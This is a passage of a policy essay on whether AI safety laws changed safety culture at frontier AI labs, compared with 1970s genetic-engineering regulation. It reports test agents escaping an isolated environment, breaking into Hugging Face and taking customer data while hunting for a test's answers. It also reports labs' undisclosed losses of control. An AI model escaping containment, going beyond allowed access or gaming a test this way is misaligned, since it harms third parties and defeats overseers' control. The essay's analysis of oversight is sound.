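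Much of this resembles what the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers looked for in nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Surveys and counts of reports can mislead here as elsewhere, but the measure has the advantage that it combines several kinds of evidence. If staff say they are comfortable raising concerns but nobody ever does, a regulator has reason to ask why.

The measure is weaker than a direct legal duty. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and the examples are only indicators, so a signatory need not meet every one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which binds everyone who sells such models in the EU. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

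The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so they cover more models. Four months of enforcement is too little time to tell whether a clause about culture affects how anyone works.

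### New documents inside the companies

On 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general, to whom SB 53 also directs whistleblowers. It still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected reports.

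OpenAI set up its anonymous reporting line in April 2024, well before legislators passed SB 53, although the document's date suggests that the law influenced the document. Anthropic also acted before the law passed. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. It also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

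In December 2025, Anthropic published a second framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents makes the legal promises easier to identify, but it also lets a company keep its more demanding promises outside the text that the state can enforce.

Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping control. OpenAI disputed this, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company admitted that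 the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

Before SB 53, a company could have ignored such a complaint. The law gave outsiders a reason to read the framework closely and OpenAI a reason to answer. But the dispute was over what a sentence meant, and a company's lawyers can win such a dispute without its researchers reconsidering any risk.

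Few people have asked the researchers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI has promised a report but has set no target for the number of replies.

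The survey could show whether people use the channels that the new policies describe. It is less suited to testing whether SB 53 made a difference, which would require answers from before the law. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. Employees with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and those who fear detection may not respond despite the precautions.

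In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long report on SB 53. Its thirteen writers argue that the law should help policymakers by producing evidence about risks. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call it a "critical first step" and want California to develop stronger outside evaluation and make sure it learns of enough serious incidents. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not try to measure whether employees became more attentive to risk.

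The report's contributors are a small example of how regulation can affect careers. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring knowledge of regulation into a laboratory, but they can also make outside experts less willing to criticise companies that might hire them.

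### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its longstanding unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's revised policy promised regular public reports on risk instead.

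Nine months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Kaplan's argument still has some force, since a careful company that stops may lose its influence over the field. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the most predictable harm is losing ground to competitors.

SB 53 could not have prevented Anthropic's change. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them change those frameworks if they publish their reasons, so a company can promise less and still comply fully. The law might even encourage companies to promise less, because an ambitious promise becomes a legal risk. However, Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the promise was in its voluntary policy.

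### An attack that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in an environment it thought was isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

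OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no provision of SB 53 required it to. The state decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, which is easy to understand from the law's definitions, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, thought settling for the narrower one had been a mistake.

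The threshold also affects employees. If a researcher had noticed in June that agents were escaping, SB 53's new protection would have applied only if they were a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. They might have been safer looking for a breach of OpenAI's published framework, because every employee can report one.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, including conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by then, so the proposed rule would have covered a problem that OpenAI's competitors shared.

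Xinhua reports that OpenAI was also setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack, and began rewriting its safety framework. These steps are closer to real changes in practice than anything the companies published in January, and OpenAI took them in response to the attack.

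### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI models are doing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

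OpenAI, however, said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers replied that they had followed the company's working rules at the time. Wang, for instance, said that she had opened a sensitive email by accident because OpenAI's technical staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

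Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the letter could discourage colleagues even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees respond to what they believe the company punishes. Korbak and colleagues wrote that before the firings, OpenAI encouraged staff to raise concerns and draw on independent experts. If so, the company had a fairly open culture that one episode could damage, and its published policy against retaliation was not enough to reassure people.

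SB 53 would probably have given little protection to someone who lost a job for speaking to METR. Its new protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, although by 2026 OpenAI depended on such evaluators to find out what had gone wrong. In their letter, the three researchers urged the company to honour its public commitment to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees.

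### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That description is almost the reverse of how safety culture was defined after Chernobyl. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

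Bonta sued under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. He asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law.

OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total partly reflects how closely OpenAI monitors its agents. The undisclosed incidents are better evidence of a problem with candour, though OpenAI may have thought some were too minor to announce.

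*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

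No court has yet judged these claims, and Bonta had good reason to make OpenAI's culture look as bad as the facts allowed. But if his account is even roughly right, SB 53 had not led OpenAI to watch its experiments closely after more than six months in force. Two days after the suit, the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state was releasing its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

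### Staff and leaders ask for limits

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" is some of the clearest evidence about attitudes. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, had signed it by 29 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They warned that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

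Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers at OpenAI. In 2024, only 15 current OpenAI employees signed the statement in favour of SB 1047. The company has grown since, but if it had 5,000 employees by 2026, the share who signed would have risen from less than 1.5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because the 2024 signers were publicly contradicting their employer. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and the company said it agreed that pacing development might become necessary. The petition also asked for an option to slow everyone down and did not support a particular bill. Even so, hundreds of people signed a warning that AI could get out of control.

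John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, signed the letter and said it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This resembles Richard McAdams's theory that laws can change behaviour by showing people what others around them think, which they often misjudge. Here a letter, rather than a law, showed people their colleagues' views.

Leaders at OpenAI became more outspoken in the following months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" about the pace of AI and wrote that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human help. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) summed up the company's position in the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

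On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a November 2026 report by The Next Web, explains that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the uncertainty in a model's predictions of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

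Kaplan responded on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at performing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

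Kaplan's reply is some evidence of serious thought about risk, because it identifies a specific way a safety rule could fail. It is also a company's response to a measure its main competitor proposed. Neither text commits its company to stop at a particular point, and neither company has changed its practice by publishing its text.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

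The three federal proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would probably affect researchers' daily work most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

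By October, companies had also begun to adopt a voluntary safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Federal and Californian officials were investigating the companies at the time, so they had strong reasons to appear responsible before Congress acted.

### Legislation, the attack or more capable models?

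The order of events gives some help in separating the possible causes.

| 2026 | Laws and incidents | What companies and their staff did |
|---|---|---|
| January | SB 53 takes effect | OpenAI publishes a revised policy on raising concerns |
| February | – | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause |
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | More than 1,000 employees ask for ways to pace AI |
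| August | – | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September | California opens an investigation of OpenAI | Pachocki urges "extreme caution" |
| October | Investigations of AI companies grow | OpenAI confirms that it fired three safety researchers |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Altman and Brockman propose limits |
| December | Three major federal proposals are pending | Kaplan responds to OpenAI's proposal |

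SB 53 is the best explanation for the documents that companies published around January, but a poor one for the summer's events, because the law had been in force for more than six months and did not change in July. The petition became news eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and OpenAI's request to California and its new precautions soon followed. The attack had also shown, more convincingly than any legislative hearing could have, that a company could lose control of its models during an ordinary test.

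But the petition was mainly about AI systems that speed up AI research, and people inside OpenAI had been discussing the idea before it became public. Wang coined the term "pacing" while working there. The organisers could have gathered more than 1,000 names in eight days, but they may well have started earlier. Growing capabilities therefore explain the subject of the warnings better than the attack does, and they made the attack possible. The attack probably affected how many people listened and when.

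The threat of regulation more plausibly explains what company leaders did in the autumn. Altman and Brockman made their proposal two weeks after California sued OpenAI, while members of Congress were circulating bills that would let the government block models. A limit that binds every company would also hurt OpenAI less than pausing alone, which is the same reasoning Kaplan gave for dropping Anthropic's commitment. Altman and Brockman may still believe what they wrote, since a policy can address a sincere fear and also serve a commercial interest.

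We have no good comparison group for separating these causes, because all the leading American laboratories heard about the attack, used the new models and faced the same federal bills, and most operate in California. If Congress abandons its bills and companies then stop discussing limits, the threat of regulation will look like the main cause. If companies still keep the new monitoring and give outside evaluators lasting access after the bills are abandoned, the attack and the growth in capabilities will look more important.

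## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: scientists facing proposed laws

AI companies don't yet know whether Congress will regulate them. American biologists were in a similar position in the 1970s, when members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to control genetic engineering research and passed none of them. The biologists had warned about the danger before politicians became involved, so there are records of what they said about it before the bills were introduced, during the debate over them and after they failed.

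The research used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They can put the recombinant DNA into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg asked other colleagues for their views and postponed the *E. coli* work that autumn. Pollack's specific objection to one experiment was enough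 to make Berg reconsider it, at a time when nobody had proposed a law.

The worry spread as the technique improved. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The participants who remained on the last morning discussed the hazards for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them.

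The academy asked Berg for help, and in July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety rules.

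Some scientists thought the committee had gone too far, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained that its statement was pompous. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought the committee should have gone further. He promised to stop some of his own experiments and sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter limits. Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, knew of nobody who broke the pause.

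### Asilomar and the fear of legislation

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 request but now wanted the pause to end without strict rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, another biologist, feared that legislators would turn the scientists' recommendations into law.

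On the third evening, a panel of lawyers made that prospect more vivid. One told the scientists that government would insist on having a say. Another described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks", so that the world would see them finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. By noon the next day, nearly everyone had agreed to resume most experiments, with safeguards matched to the estimated hazard, and not to do others. Four or five people voted against, including Watson and Lederberg.

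The threat of regulation therefore seems to have made the scientists more cautious in 1975, at least in what they agreed to. Even scientists who doubted the danger had reason to accept limits, because a profession that controls itself has a good argument against a law. Fredrickson worked from tape recordings of the meeting and interviews with participants, but was also director of the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had a stake in showing that scientists could govern themselves with the agency's help.

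### Federal guidelines and a city ordinance

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost at once and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research at institutions that took NIH money. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations partly because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them more easily as knowledge improved.

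The same month, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for this research. Scientists testified on both sides. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed the laboratory, and the council was considering a ban. Berg (1976) wrote to the mayor and council that the risks were "largely conjectural" and that the new guidelines were stricter than any scientific evidence required. Two years earlier, Berg had asked scientists worldwide to stop some of these experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. In his letter to Cambridge, he did not deny that there were risks, but he put the burden of proof on those who wanted a ban.

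The council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study the question. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, taught environmental policy at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy. After several months of testimony, including a staged debate between scientists, the board recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. In February 1977, the council turned this advice into an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, and added local oversight.

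Cambridge's scientists had to explain the hazards of their work to people who did not share their assumptions, and to answer opponents from their own field. Supporters of the strong form of the claim have this kind of debate in mind, but nobody surveyed the scientists before and after it. Berg's letter suggests that the prospect of a ban led at least one leading biologist to give more weight to the weakness of the case against the research than to the uncertainty about its hazards.

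### The bills of 1977

By early 1977, people on all sides expected Congress to pass a law and were arguing about its contents. In March, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum sang "We shall not be cloned" and taunted the speakers with a banner quoting Hitler. A biologist tore up the banner.

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an eleven-member commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six members would have to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. A milder House bill left regulation to the federal health department. Sullivan wrote in *Legislating the Laboratories*, a New York Times article from that summer, that many researchers had concluded the House bill was the best they could hope for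 because they feared cities and states would add stricter rules or ban the research.

Scientists now organised against the bills. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led the lobbying. At two Gordon Research Conferences that summer, 277 participants signed protests. Of these, 137 were specialists in nucleic acids, the field whose scientists had raised the alarm at a similar conference four years before. The other 140 made up about 85 per cent of the 164 biologists at a separate meeting. They wrote that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered" and warned that regulation could deprive society of advances in health and farming.

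Some of the language was much stronger. Watson complained that "hysterics" had filled laboratories with imaginary monsters. Others compared the bills to the Soviet government's destruction of genetics under Trofim Lysenko. Sullivan pointed out that this comparison was flawed because Congress, unlike the Soviet officials, was trying to decide what was safe rather than what was true. Positions hardened much as they later did over SB 1047, but here some of the people playing down the danger had been the first to warn of it.

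The scientists also had new evidence. Researchers had worried most about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that adding foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. They heard that K-12 had failed to establish itself in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. Curtiss had spent much of the previous two years trying to breed a version of K-12 too weak to survive outside special laboratory conditions, and reported success. Other researchers showed that bacteria sometimes exchange genes in nature, which made the laboratory combinations seem less novel.

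Berg and several colleagues were meanwhile preparing a public letter against the bills. In September 1977 Berg (1977) sent four versions to Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins University and told him that Kennedy was withdrawing the Senate bill. Berg thought that if an academy committee also opposed legislation, the push for a law might end and "our public statement would be unnecessary". The statement was evidently meant mainly to stop a law. House members drafted another bill the following winter, but Congress never passed one.

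### Did evidence or the threat of law change their minds?

Berg is the best person to follow through the controversy because so many of the letters survive, including one that Berg (1979) sent to a West German committee after the American bills had failed.

| Date | Rules in force or under discussion | Berg's view of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | None | Serious enough to defer two kinds of experiment |
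| July 1976 | New NIH guidelines; a possible ban in Cambridge | Largely conjectural; the guidelines are stricter than the evidence requires |
| September 1977 | Bills in Congress | The early concern was premature and probably unwarranted |
| Early 1978 | A new House bill | The early fears were exaggerated and unwarranted |
| July 1979 | Looser NIH guidelines; a possible West German law | Largely laid to rest; most of the research needs no special restraint |

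The table fits two explanations. Berg may have learned that the risk was lower than it had seemed, or he may have described it as lower because he was arguing against a law on every occasion after 1974.

Fredrickson's account supports the first. Most participants at Asilomar were molecular biologists with little training in disease. When Anderson asked members of one panel whether they had ever handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. The Falmouth meeting brought in specialists in intestinal infections, and it is reasonable to worry less after hearing from them.

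Curtiss's case supports this explanation particularly well. In 1974 he wanted tighter limits than Berg did, and he then did much of the work on making K-12 safer. If he had only wanted to avoid regulation, he would probably not have started by asking for more of it.

The historian Susan Wright favours the second explanation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she attributes the shift mainly to the interests of leading researchers and the young biotechnology industry. She argues that the evidence alone can't explain why controls tightened and then loosened, because much remained uncertain throughout the 1970s. British scientists could read the same experimental results as Americans, but their government's advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and between 1976 and 1978 British policy took a different course from American policy. The two countries' policies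 converged again once both were worried about international competition.

In *Genetic Alchemy*, Krimsky also examines how scientists argued over uncertain risks, including their dispute about what the Falmouth experts had agreed on. The experts had unanimously ruled out an epidemic of K-12, but they had not settled whether K-12 could pass new DNA to hardier bacteria or harm someone who worked with it every day. Politicians and journalists could easily assume that the experts had settled all three questions.

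The timing also gives the critics some support. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to spread new genes in the gut, and one panel's report there included similar calculations. Fredrickson may be right that the meeting moved too fast for people to absorb them, but the same reasoning became much more popular when Congress was about to act. NIH researchers tested the risk more directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, but they published their main results only in March 1979, several months after the agency had relaxed its guidelines.

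However, the private letters contain no sign that Berg and Nathans secretly feared the research. Nathans (1978) agreed that it was a good time to speak publicly and suggested corrections to the draft. He questioned an overstated claim about what the research had achieved and a mention of public anxiety, but did not object to the claims about safety. Berg and Nathans might have been careful about what they put in writing if they were hiding a danger, but the simpler explanation is that they believed what they planned to publish.

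Scientists probably became less worried because of new evidence more than because of the threat of law. Their fears did not return when the American bills failed, and decades of further research have not revived them. The threat of law better explains the timing and tone of their statements, and why hundreds of people signed protests instead of waiting for more experiments. It may also have discouraged scientists who were still worried from saying so, since voicing concern about laboratory staff in the summer of 1977 would have given Kennedy an argument for his bill.

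Scientists became less worried about the hazard even as they thought about it more carefully than they had in 1971. The controversy led them to feed E. coli K-12 to volunteers, breed weakened bacteria and consult experts they had previously ignored, and they concluded that the hazard was small. This matters for the claim about AI bills because a survey that measured only worry would have missed the more careful thinking.

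### What changed at the bench

Before the controversy, many molecular biologists were casual about germs. Fredrickson describes centrifuges that gave off a mist of *E. coli* and researchers who handled viruses on open benches. They moved liquids by sucking them into a glass tube, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and their mouths. Microbiologists had learned more careful habits with germs they knew to be dangerous, but many newcomers from other fields had only basic training and were more anxious about losing a scientific race.

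The 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 required little beyond ordinary good practice. P3 required special ventilation and cabinets to keep germs away from the researcher, and P4 resembled the laboratories governments had built for biological weapons work. Many experiments also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria or carriers of DNA that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

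The rules also made each project's principal investigator responsible for supervising the staff's safety practices and reporting problems in writing to both the NIH and the institution's biosafety committee. The Asilomar participants had already gone home to explain the restrictions to their staff and ask university leaders for safer laboratories. In 1979 Berg wrote that the guidelines had "educated scientists to the anxieties that were raised" and taught them how to work safely. This is direct testimony that rules made researchers notice a hazard. But Berg had reason to praise the guidelines, because he was trying to persuade the West Germans that guidelines were enough.

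Scientists could follow the safety rules without believing in the danger. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped write the guidelines but called the dangers imaginary. After an environmental group found that the NIH's files lacked a required agreement for his research, the agency held up grants for that work for five months. Investigators interviewed people in his laboratory, and none said he had ever ignored the safety rules. Thomas still dismissed the risk, but the change in how he worked would have been enough to protect his staff if the danger had been real.

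The best-known breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers were racing several other groups to copy the insulin gene. In January 1977 an NIH committee provisionally approved a new DNA carrier, pBR322, for such work, but researchers could not use it until the agency's director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German scientist who had been in the country for only six months, heard about the approval secondhand, by telephone. He thought it meant he could use the carrier and started work. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

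| 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The committee provisionally approves pBR322; Ullrich begins using it |
| 4 February | Ullrich learns at a laboratory meeting that the director has not certified it |
| Early March | Ullrich confirms that the bacteria contain the rat insulin gene |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 23 May | The laboratory's leaders announce that they have copied the gene with another, certified carrier |
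| 7 July | The director certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | The journal *Science* reveals the breach |

The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. According to Cook-Deegan's chronology, they kept it for six weeks after the February meeting. The leaders did not mention the breach when they announced their success. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned their findings.

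The breach also points to flaws in the rules. The forbidden carrier turned out to be safer than the approved one Ullrich used instead, so obeying the guidelines slightly increased whatever risk there was. The NIH office that ran the system admitted that it was "desperately understaffed", and its committee met every few months, while days mattered to the competing scientists. Still, because a rule required it, Ullrich destroyed the first mammalian gene anyone had copied. Without the rule, few researchers would have done so over a hazard they considered remote.

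Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a law if the breach had become public that spring. This gave everyone who knew about it a reason to keep quiet, though it doesn't prove that anyone did so for that reason. The case also illustrates a drawback of the threat of regulation. Scientists who want to show they can govern themselves will follow the rules more carefully, but they also have more to lose by admitting a mistake. Cook-Deegan believes most scientists complied at first because they worried about the hazard, and soon also because a violation could have lost them public trust and threatened the whole field.

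The precautions outlasted the bills, though in a weaker form. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, but they still contained parts of the Asilomar agreement in 1990. Scientists who broke the guidelines could still lose the agency's funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, secretly put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, violating both the guidelines and rules on human research. He resigned as head of a department and lost several grants.

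None of this shows that the new habits prevented any illness. None of the feared diseases had appeared by 1991, but we would expect the same if they had never been possible.

### Life scientists and bioterrorism

Thirty years later, life scientists had a different reason to worry about their work. The 2001 terrorist attacks and the anthrax letters that followed drew attention to "dual-use" research, which has a beneficial purpose but could be misused to cause harm. In 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the National Research Council surveyed American life scientists about it. The Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports the results.

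The organisers invited 10,000 AAAS members, and fewer than one in five answered. About 15 per cent of those who did, or 260 people, said they had changed their work because of the danger of misuse. Some had dropped a project, ended a collaboration or held back results. Often no law or guideline required them to do this.

People who had already thought about bioterrorism were probably more likely to reply, so 15 per cent is almost certainly too high for life scientists in general. If none of those who didn't reply had changed anything, the share among all 10,000 invited would be 2.6 per cent, which is still a meaningful number of scientists changing their research without being told to.

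The scientists' motives are harder to determine. Congress had tightened the law on dangerous germs after the attacks, and a scientist who abandoned such a project may have been avoiding paperwork or suspicion as much as a hazard. The survey also relied on what people remembered doing, and nobody checked whether their choices reduced any risk. Ending a collaboration could even make research less safe if the partner was the one who understood the germ.

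The respondents seemed fairly willing to accept oversight, as long as scientists designed and ran it. The biologists at Asilomar had likewise accepted limits most readily when they could write them. The respondents also wanted a clearer idea of which research was worrying and what they should do about it.

### Asilomar after fifty years

Scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Some of them held a mock burial of the original conference on the beach, according to *Fifty years after 'Asilomar,' scientists meet again to debate biotech's modern-day threats* (Cohen, 2025). Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, described three competing accounts of the original meeting. In the first, scientists took responsibility for their work and set an example.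 In the second, they disrupted valuable research for no good reason. In the third, an elite protected itself from outside control.

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had lectured the scientists in 1975, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that the scientists who came were "mostly worked up" about how thrilling the research would be. He was speaking half a century later, but his memory fits what he told them at the time. He said then that the conference resembled any other highly technical scientific meeting, and called this "counter-phobic behavior", which means plunging into what one fears. Excitement can also coexist with caution, since most of the scientists wanted to return to their experiments but still voted for rules that would slow their work.

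A harsher anniversary article, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that self-regulation may protect scientists' freedom in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust" among the public. Some of that distrust was there from the start. At Asilomar, a group that included molecular biologists circulated a letter in which they argued that their profession could not regulate the research wisely on its own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

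## Nuclear power and chemicals: self-regulation under threat of law

Nuclear and chemical companies began to police themselves in earnest only after disasters, whereas American biologists wrote safety rules for genetic engineering before the research had hurt anyone. A reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and a gas leak killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984. Executives expected stricter laws, and both industries set up self-regulation programmes that still exist.

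The evidence on the two programmes is more mixed than many writers suggest when they treat the nuclear one as a success and the chemical one as a failure. Still, the programmes differ in ways that help to explain when the threat of a law changes how people work.

### Attitudes before Three Mile Island

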